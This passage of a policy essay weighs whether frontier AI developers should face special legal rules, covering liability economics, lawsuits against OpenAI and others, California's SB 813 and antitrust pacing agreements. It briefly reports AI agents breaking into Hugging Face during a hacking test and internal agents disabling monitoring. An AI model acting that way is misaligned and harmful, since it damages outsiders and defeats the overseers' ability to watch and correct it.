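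When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, announced cases against several companies, its chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. One of the companies was DoNotPay, which had advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer and, the FTC alleged, had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. The agency needed no AI statute, because it was already illegal to advertise abilities a product doesn't have. The attorneys general of California and New Jersey later issued formal advice on how their states' existing laws apply to AI, according to Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025).

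Ordinary law can also cost a frontier developer a lot of money. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case that three authors brought on behalf of a much larger group of copyright owners. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025) describes how the claimants would share the settlement.

One drawback of special regimes, which general law mostly avoids, is *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. An agency that dealt only with frontier developers would depend on them for information and probably for staff. Judges are less dependent on any one industry because they hear many kinds of cases.

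Compliance costs may also protect the leading companies. If special rules cost every developer $50 million a year, the expense would be small for Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran. A start-up that had raised $100 million would run out of money in two years. This is a real drawback of special rules, but lawsuits also favour rich companies, since a $1.5 billion settlement would have bankrupted most start-ups.

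Supporters of equal rules also distrust claims that these firms are exceptionally dangerous or exceptionally well-meaning. Much of the evidence for the danger comes from the firms' own executives, and a warning that a product could overpower humanity also makes the product sound impressive. People who sue AI companies often quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. One of them, who sued OpenAI in Hawaii, conceded that Altman was probably joking in an essay that Today Headline republished as *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. Amodei was serious when he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, but nobody can check that number against past cases.

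OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is much better evidence than executives' predictions, because it happened and outside investigators examined it. The predictions are hard to check. That is a good reason to base rules on incidents and tests instead, but it doesn't show that the danger is ordinary.

### Which other firms?

"The same rules as other firms" can mean that a frontier developer should face rules no stricter than a software company's, or that it should face rules at least as strict as those for a company in a hazardous industry. These two readings lead to opposite conclusions about safety rules.

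Whether a safety rule for AI developers counts as special treatment depends on which ordinary firms they are compared with. A software company can usually release a program whenever it likes, use its terms of service to limit customers' claims against it, and fix the faults later. A drug maker has to convince a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and nobody may run a nuclear reactor without a licence. If a developer's new model might help criminals break into hospital networks, making the developer wait for approval would be special treatment compared with software companies, which can release a product and deal with any lawsuits afterwards, but letting it skip approval would be special treatment compared with drug makers.

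Alexander treats corporate law and lawsuits as the baseline, which fits the comparison with software. Four advocacy groups that sued five frontier developers in November 2026 instead compare AI companies to hazardous industries. They argue that no other industry may treat developing unsafe products as inevitable, or regulate itself while doing so, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs one of the groups, said that AI companies "should be no different" from other industries whose products threaten the public, in a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Although he spoke of equal treatment, he was asking for a complete stop to the development of more capable models.

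So a belief in equal treatment doesn't settle which rules a developer should face. Regulators must first decide which other firms it resembles, and under the finance slogan "same activity, same risk, same rules", they would decide by risk. A frontier developer resembles an ordinary software company in some of its work and a higher-risk firm in the rest. Selling a subscription for drafting emails is much like any software company's business. In September 2026 Anthropic was defending a suit over how it had advertised the amount of use that Claude subscriptions include (Mealey's, *Anthropic*, 2026), and deciding that suit doesn't require a theory of catastrophic risk. Training and releasing a model that can attack computer networks creates risks that selling an email-drafting subscription does not.

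Courts have long applied different liability rules to different activities of the same company. Under the doctrine of *strict liability* for abnormally dangerous activities, a company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for damage to the neighbours' houses however careful it was. If one of its lorries hits a parked car, it normally pays only if the driver was careless. Courts have not settled whether to treat training a frontier model like blasting, and there is a fair case against doing so, because most training runs have hurt nobody.

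### When a firm can't pay for the harm

Even a company that is strictly liable can't pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is *judgment-proof* if it could cause more harm than it could ever pay for. Lawsuits make firms careful by making them expect to pay, so a firm has no financial reason to worry about the part of the harm that it couldn't pay. In a simple model:

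expected payment = chance of the harm × chance that the victims win × the harm or the firm's value, whichever is smaller

If a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm to other people, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If a precaution costing $400 million a year would remove that risk, buying it would make society $600 million a year better off. Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1947 decision that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. By that standard, any developer in this position ought to buy the precaution.

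If the developer is worth $100 billion and the victims are certain to win, it expects to pay $100 million a year, a thousandth of its value. It will therefore save $300 million by skipping the precaution and risking bankruptcy. A developer worth $2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's market value after its listing according to Moran, could pay the full $1 trillion. It expects to pay $1 billion a year, so it will buy the precaution.

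| Firm's value | Possible harm | Yearly chance of harm | Chance that victims win | Expected payment a year | Buys the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | $100 million | No |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | $1 billion | Yes |
| $2 trillion | $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | Certain | $200 million | No |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | $100 million | No |

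The dividing line in this example is $400 billion, because the precaution costs $400 million, a thousandth of that. Several of the largest developers are worth more than $400 billion. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the small firm that Sloan thought might really be a lab, at $32 billion in 2025, so it would probably fall below the line.

This argument for special rules is therefore weaker for larger developers. Someone who relied on it alone would impose special rules on small developers and leave the largest ones to the courts. Most people who want stricter AI laws have the largest developers in mind, so they need other arguments as well.

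Counting a firm's whole market value overstates what victims could collect, because a company that had just caused a catastrophe would no longer be worth $2 trillion. This matters less for deterrence, since the owners lose the same $2 trillion whether victims take it or customers leave. A more serious problem is that a rich parent company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, and courts seldom make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts. This may be one reason West Virginia sued eight separate OpenAI entities in October 2026, a lawsuit reported in The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

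Even a very large firm can also be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of $10 trillion in harm is again an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but a firm worth $2 trillion could pay only a fifth of the damages. Lawsuits least deter the rarest and worst outcomes, which are the main reason people give for regulating frontier developers.

Shavell also found that the result depends on the liability rule. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $300 million a year and would halve the risk, and the firm is worth $400 billion. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay $400 million a year without the precaution and $200 million with it, so it won't spend $300 million to save $200 million. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the required care owes nothing, so the precaution saves the whole $400 million and the firm buys it. But this works only if courts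 know which precautions to require. Engineers still disagree about how to keep an AI agent from escaping a test, so a developer can't be sure what a judge will call reasonable.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Full cover would cost the $100 billion firm at least $1 billion a year, ten times what its owners expect to lose, so the firm wouldn't choose to buy it. If the law required full cover, and the insurer waived the premium for firms that removed the risk, the firm could save about $1 billion by spending $400 million. However, the firm might not find an insurer. The advocacy groups' lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

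### What size doesn't fix

The calculation for the $2 trillion firm assumed that its victims were sure to win, but often they wouldn't be. If someone uses a model to design a weapon or plan a fraud, the victims may never learn that a model was involved. Even if they do, the developer can argue that the criminal would have managed without it, or that the criminal's own choice was the real cause. If victims have only a 1 in 10 chance of proving their case, the $2 trillion firm expects to pay $100 million a year, the same as the judgment-proof firm, so it also skips the precaution. In this example, it pays for the precaution only if the victims' chance is above 40%.

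Courts could in theory make up for this by awarding ten times the harm whenever victims win. But ten times $1 trillion is $10 trillion, and the firm could still lose at most $2 trillion. Its expected payment would rise only to $200 million, so it still wouldn't buy the precaution.

Courts are only beginning to face these questions about causation. Survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and families of those killed are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in it. OpenAI denies that its products were connected to the shooting. It has asked a federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued over her death in a murder-suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her son's delusions, according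 to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. She was an outsider, so she could not have protected herself by switching to a safer product.

A developer can also do harm before it has sold anything. Product liability generally covers products that a company has sold or distributed, and most consumer protection cases concern what a company told its customers. Neither fits a model that attacks someone during a test. Negligence law does not require a sale, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue for the damage. Criminal law is a worse fit, because the main federal computer-crime statute generally requires intent, and *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' actions. Athrappully also notes that in civil cases, California law bars an AI developer from arguing in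 its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

California is now testing how far ordinary law reaches into a developer's internal work. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had misled the public about safety and had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major developer had identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it had produced since July. If California wins, it will be hard to argue that the law can't reach a developer until it releases a model. But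 Bonta could bring this case because people outside OpenAI found out about the break-in, and nobody can sue over an incident they don't know about. He also complains that the company's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations.

Money can't undo a death, but a large enough award can still make firms careful. American agencies value a life at $10 million or more when they weigh the costs of a safety rule, so the $1 trillion in the example corresponds to about 100,000 deaths. Families who sue usually recover less than $10 million for each death, because in most states the award mainly covers what they themselves have lost, such as the dead person's earnings. A company that considered only what it might owe in damages would therefore spend too little on preventing deaths, even if it could pay every claim.

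If an AI system killed everyone, or permanently took control away from people, no court would be left to award damages, so a firm of any size would expect to pay nothing. Its executives have some reason to be careful apart from lawsuits, since they would presumably die too. People disagree greatly about how likely such an outcome is, but those who think it plausible can't rely on liability to prevent it.

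### Asking a court to act first

Plaintiffs can also seek an *injunction*, a court order that makes someone do something or stop doing it. A court can issue one before the harm occurs, so an injunction avoids many of the problems with damages.

The first suits to attract wide attention were mostly about harm to users. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. Seven more suits followed that November, alleging among other things that the company had rushed out GPT-4o despite internal warnings, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. OpenAI now faces dozens of private cases.

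Some states have asked courts to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. On 14 October 2026 eight states, in separate suits, accused OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of the public. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, changes to the chatbot, and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values. The ban would go well beyond the harm to teenagers at the centre of the suits. Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026) reports that Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models until it added safety measures. That request was still pending in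 mid-November.

The advocacy groups' suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business goes furthest. Its lawyers include Matthew Platkin, who as New Jersey's attorney general had issued one of the advisories on applying existing law to AI. The groups want an order that bars each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one. They rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which allows suits over unlawful business practices, including practices that break some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

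- having AI systems improve themselves,
- developing AI as capable as people or more so,
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks,
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

No court had ruled on these claims by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response.

A private plaintiff under section 17200 must have lost money or property. The groups say the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, which makes this part of the case more plausible.

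Showing that the practices are unlawful will be harder. Platkin goes too far in saying that it is "patently illegal" to develop and release a product that the company knows is unsafe in any respect. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars, and the legal test is whether the danger is unreasonable. Public nuisance law is also unpredictable outside its traditional uses. California courts applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers.

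Judges may also hesitate to stop a company over harm that hasn't happened yet. In 2024 two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against a case over an AI tool that could write fake customer reviews. They called the harm speculative because the complaint didn't allege that anyone had posted the reviews, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement*. The advocacy groups can point to actual break-ins, but those did far less damage than the catastrophe the groups want to prevent.

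Earlier attempts to stop development this way didn't succeed. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported that a proposed class action in June 2023 asked for a temporary freeze on OpenAI's products. In the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. That argument is convenient for OpenAI, which Congress has barely regulated, but a judge would find it difficult to run a freeze. Someone would have to decide whether each new model was more capable than the last, although a model can be better at mathematics and worse at hacking. The judge would need engineers, tests and regular access to the companies' computers, and would in effect run a small regulatory agency covering only the companies named in the suit.

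These cases may also make developers less open. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its report in October that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. The advocacy groups quote executives' warnings to show that the companies knew about the danger. A lawyer trying to limit a developer's liability might sensibly advise it to investigate and publish less. A law requiring every developer to report incidents would remove much of the disadvantage of being open, because a company could no longer avoid it by keeping quiet.

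Ordinary law can discourage developers from slowing down together. Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to restrict what they produce. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that AI users have brought a proposed class action accusing the leading platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating, and that in November a federal judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceX's AI business from the rest. This appears to be the suit that Bot Mutiny says alleges an illegal agreement to slow AI development. A developer that fears losing customers if it pauses alone might pause if its rivals did too, but agreeing to do so may be illegal under the rules for ordinary firms. Legislators could require the pause or exempt the agreement from antitrust law, and either would be a special rule for AI developers.

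## Whether a safety mission earns lighter treatment

Unlike most special rules proposed for AI, an antitrust exemption would lighten a developer's obligations. So would proposals to protect developers from lawsuits or override state AI laws with a federal one. Supporters usually appeal to a developer's safety mission, the value of its research or the national interest. Some of these arguments are good, but hardly any depend on which developer has the best intentions.

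### Why a careful developer might deserve help

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a middle way. Amodei argues that refusing to build advanced AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore tried to start a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety too. On this reasoning, a rule that made Anthropic lose its lead could make the whole industry less careful.

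The argument works only if it matters a great deal who builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers choose how carefully to train a model and whether to hold it back. He also says one company can influence the others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

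In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this mechanism but notes that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever it does. He also thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He points out that a company can lead on safety from second place, as Amodei admits.

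OpenAI's response to a promise by Anthropic is better evidence of influence than the recruits' stories. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access as employees. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI. But Anthropic had this influence without any legal privilege. If a safety rule applies to every developer, a careful developer loses little of its lead, because its rivals have to slow down too. It may even gain, since it probably already does some of what the rule requires.

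Amodei himself asks for heavier rules. In a June 2026 essay, he proposed regulating AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and the power to block a release (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). This counts in his favour, although rules that slow everyone also suit whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

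Foreign competition is a harder problem, because an American rule doesn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he supports tighter limits on selling China advanced chips. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Whether the United States could slow down that much and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead, which is in dispute. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders put Chinese and open-source developers only a few months behind. If the lead is six months, and China neither slows down nor runs short of chips, a one-year American pause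 would leave China six months ahead.

That would be a real loss, but it would be the same whether the law delayed a developer with a safety mission or one without. The national interest is therefore a reason for caution about strict rules for any American developer. It can also lead to stricter treatment. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls.

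Developers can also cite research as a reason for lighter rules. People learn how models misbehave by training and testing them, so requiring a permit for every experiment would slow safety research too. But research can hurt outsiders. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and that about 95% of them were running an internal research model. A broad exemption for research would have covered most of those agents.

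Developers also know more about their models than any official does, so one might count a developer's own safety policy as compliance. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does something similar by requiring each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. ARI object that no American law requires the framework to be good enough for the risks. A developer that promises little can comply easily, while one that promises more risks penalties for falling short. ARI want developers' expertise to inform the rules but don't want developers to set them alone.

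### When an organisation's form is a reason to trust it

The best theory behind trusting a mission comes from the law professor Henry Hansmann, in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Hansmann argued that nonprofits exist in industries where for-profit companies could do the same work because of *contract failure*, which occurs when buyers can't judge what they are getting. Someone who gives $100 to feed strangers abroad never sees the food. A company could deliver $60 worth and pay the other $40 to its owners without the donor knowing. Families choosing a nursing home have a milder version of the same problem.

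Hansmann argued that a nonprofit reduces this problem because it may not pay its surplus to the people who control it, a rule he called the *nondistribution constraint*. The managers of a food charity could still deliver only $60 worth of food from a $100 donation, but they couldn't take the remaining $40 as a dividend, so they would have much less reason to cheat. They might still pay themselves too much or waste the money, and states often enforce the constraint badly.

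Hansmann's theory fits AI in one respect, in that customers can't see how carefully a developer tested its model. Patients can't easily judge a dialysis centre either. The higher death rate at for-profit centres is what Hansmann would have predicted, though it doesn't prove he was right about the cause.

But many of the people AI might harm aren't customers, and the constraint protects them much less. Suppose a nonprofit hospital saves $1 million a year by burning its waste beside a village, and spends the money on treating patients. The villagers breathe the smoke even though the managers keep none of the money. People who believe strongly in a mission may put outsiders at risk to fund it. The leaders of an AI nonprofit could be especially tempted to do so if they thought humanity's future depended on their staying ahead.

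The theory gives almost no support for lighter treatment of a PBC with equity investors. Suppose a developer could save $100 million by skipping a safety test. In a PBC the saving would belong to the shareholders, who usually include the executives deciding whether to run the test, whereas nobody in a nonprofit could take it as profit. The directors' duty to balance other interests allows them to run the test, but they would still profit from skipping it. A founder's pledge to give money away helps somewhat, but the founder still receives the money first, which Hansmann's constraint would prevent.

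A nonprofit that owns part of a for-profit is an intermediate case. The OpenAI Foundation can't distribute profits to its directors, but the company it controls can pay dividends. If OpenAI paid out the $100 million, about $25 million would go to the Foundation and the rest to investors and employees. OpenAI's earlier structure, which capped investors' returns, was closer to Hansmann's model, though the cap was very high.

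Hansmann's reasoning applies better to the people who supervise these companies. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they wouldn't profit personally from rushing a model's release. But executives with large shareholdings decide when to release models, and the trustees can intervene only by replacing directors. A rule that granted privileges to companies with disinterested supervisors would therefore need evidence that those supervisors could stop a release.

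### Checking a mission from outside

Auditors can follow a nonprofit's money to see whether it has paid out profits, but they have no such way to tell whether executives sincerely put safety first. A careless company could copy a careful company's mission statement, and many would if the law rewarded it.

The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes are a partial answer. They would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to, and would report incidents. But they would be checking conduct, so a regulator would have no good reason to be harsher on a developer that passed the same checks but had no special mission.

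The leading developers' records give little reason to trust them in advance. ARI says all three have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. Amodei replies that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices and sometimes doesn't. An official would need to know in advance which it would do, and couldn't learn that from a mission statement.

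A legal privilege can also outlast the people who earned it. Founders retire or change their minds, and xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation within about a year, but a statute normally stays in force until legislators repeal it. Legislators could sensibly make the privilege expire after a year or two unless the developer passed a new inspection, but the developer would then again be earning its treatment through its conduct rather than its mission.

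### From a liability shield to a voluntary audit

The history of California's SB 813 shows how one such privilege shrank. The idea was to reward developers for accepting private inspection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that governments authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. In return, those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball thought a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that rival certifiers could try different methods.

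The original bill, of March 2025, went much further. If a certifier had approved an AI model or application, the certificate was a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, unless the defendant had acted intentionally. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. (Ball had left self-driving cars out of his proposal.)

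The committee also worried that certifiers competing for developers' business would lower their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and had Ball as a fellow, hoped to become a certifier itself. Business groups and lawyers who represent injured consumers rarely take the same side, but both opposed the bill. The lawyers argued that a developer could already show a court that it had followed good standards, and that the court could decide how much that counted.

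State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to weaken the shield in response to the criticism. Under the version described in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could rebut that presumption with evidence.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different text on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving independent auditors, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An auditor may take payment from the company it inspects, but the payment may not depend on the result. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office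 of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

The consumer lawyers largely got what they wanted. The signed law is better than the original bill, because lawsuits already give developers too little reason to take some worthwhile precautions, and the shield would have given them even less. But Ball offered protection because developers may not volunteer for a demanding inspection if they get little in return. If they don't volunteer under the signed law, California could make audits compulsory, as Illinois's legislature has voted to do for large frontier developers.

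### Federal override and the White House Accord

Overriding state law, which lawyers call *preemption*, would also help developers by letting them follow one national law instead of a separate one in each state. That would lower costs even for a company that wants strict rules. But if the federal law were weak, preemption would amount to deregulation. ARI would allow preemption only where Congress had enacted strong standards, and would preserve people's right to sue under state law. Amodei also opposes broad preemption, according to thezvi.

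Congress had not passed such a law when Amodei set out his principles for one in November 2026. One draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require each large developer to hire a licensed auditor, called an independent verification organisation, twice a year. California's Assembly committee noted that SB 813 shares this concept, but SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire one.

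The White House has so far preferred to seek promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

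The Accord doesn't exempt anyone from existing law. It gives signatories a privilege only if officials accept it as a substitute for binding rules. It also doesn't distinguish between developers with a safety mission and those without one. Meta, an ordinary corporation, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same document as Anthropic.

### Permission to slow down together

The case for an antitrust exemption is stronger than for the other privileges because a developer may be unable to act safely alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, even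 though all would do better if everyone cooperated.

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause for three months. Each developer that carries on creates a risk of an accident that would lead to lawsuits and restrictions for both, with an expected cost of $2 billion to each. Pausing costs a developer $1 billion in delayed sales if its rival also pauses, and $5 billion if the rival carries on and takes its customers. A developer that carries on while its rival pauses gains $4 billion in new business.

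| One developer's result | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | Loses $1 billion | Loses $7 billion |
| It carries on | Gains $2 billion | Loses $4 billion |

Each developer is $3 billion better off carrying on, whatever its rival does. If both carry on, though, each is $3 billion worse off than if both had paused. An enforceable agreement would solve this problem, but a better mission statement wouldn't, because even a developer that wanted to pause would be afraid to do it alone.

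A price-fixing cartel has the same structure as an agreement to pause for safety. Two companies that agree to sell less can both make more money, and each is tempted to break the agreement. A safety pause differs in its effect on other people, who may avoid a disaster but also have to wait for better products. The companies shouldn't judge that trade-off themselves.

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing benefits to competition against harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output and put it in the first group, and that a safety motive probably wouldn't save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on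 price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

Other lawyers think an exemption is unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver merely to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. They are probably right that companies can talk without one. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and a warning that a model had escaped a test is similar. But that guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to release a model or how much computing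 power to train it with.

Amodei's request concerned some of these harder cases. He wrote that certain kinds of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

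A common safety standard can also stop companies from exceeding it. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they collaborated on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. An agreement among AI developers could likewise set a minimum level of testing and discourage anyone from going beyond it.

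The legal position was still unsettled in the autumn. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began looking for a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when aicentral described the gap in *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department had offered to meet any developer with a specific concern and was reportedly considering new guidance. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies were still asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption in October.

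Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it counts more against a broad exemption than a narrow one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may deter cooperation even when it would clearly reduce risk. Congress could let a public agency approve a particular pause for a fixed time, publish its terms, and bar the companies from discussing prices. Outside evaluators could check that the companies complied. The exemption would have to be open to any frontier developer, because a pause that included only those with a safety mission would leave out the rivals they most feared.

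### Public ownership

Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that market incentives captured both companies, whose founders had set out to protect the public from those incentives. They would restore that original purpose by removing the investors. If investors abandon the companies, they want the government to turn the research and product teams into national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres, much as they run water and electricity supplies.

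A public laboratory would come closer to Hansmann's model than a PBC does, because it would have no shareholders to pay. With a fixed budget from Congress, it also wouldn't have to release a model early to meet its bills. But political leaders who wanted to beat China could press it just as hard as investors would, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Schneier and Sanders's plan could also drive away staff, because it would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. Many could go to Google or Meta, which would still be private, and the new public laboratories might soon fall behind those companies.

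Their proposal also depends on a financial collapse, which looked less plausible after Anthropic listed at around $2 trillion in November 2026 than when they wrote in August. Waiting for a collapse is also risky, because a developer close to bankruptcy might become less safe, like the struggling airlines in Rose's study, months before the government took over.

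## How other industries separate research from commercial operation

A law that regulated AI research more lightly than AI products would need a way to tell the two apart. That is hard at a frontier developer, where the model researchers are testing may be on sale to customers a month later. Legislators and regulators have drawn similar lines in other hazardous industries for decades, using very different criteria and with mixed success.

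### Nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 provides two main kinds of licence for American reactors, one for industrial or commercial use (section 103) and one for research and development (section 104(c)). For research reactors, the regulator must impose only the "minimum amount of regulation" needed to protect the public and national security, and must allow "widespread and diverse research and development", according to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*.

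The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates research reactors more lightly than commercial ones, but it requires a licence for both. The operator of a research reactor must keep within safety limits and admit inspectors. The owner of a commercial reactor must also go through an expert committee's review and a mandatory hearing, and gets a licence for a fixed term of at most 40 years, according to the NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026).

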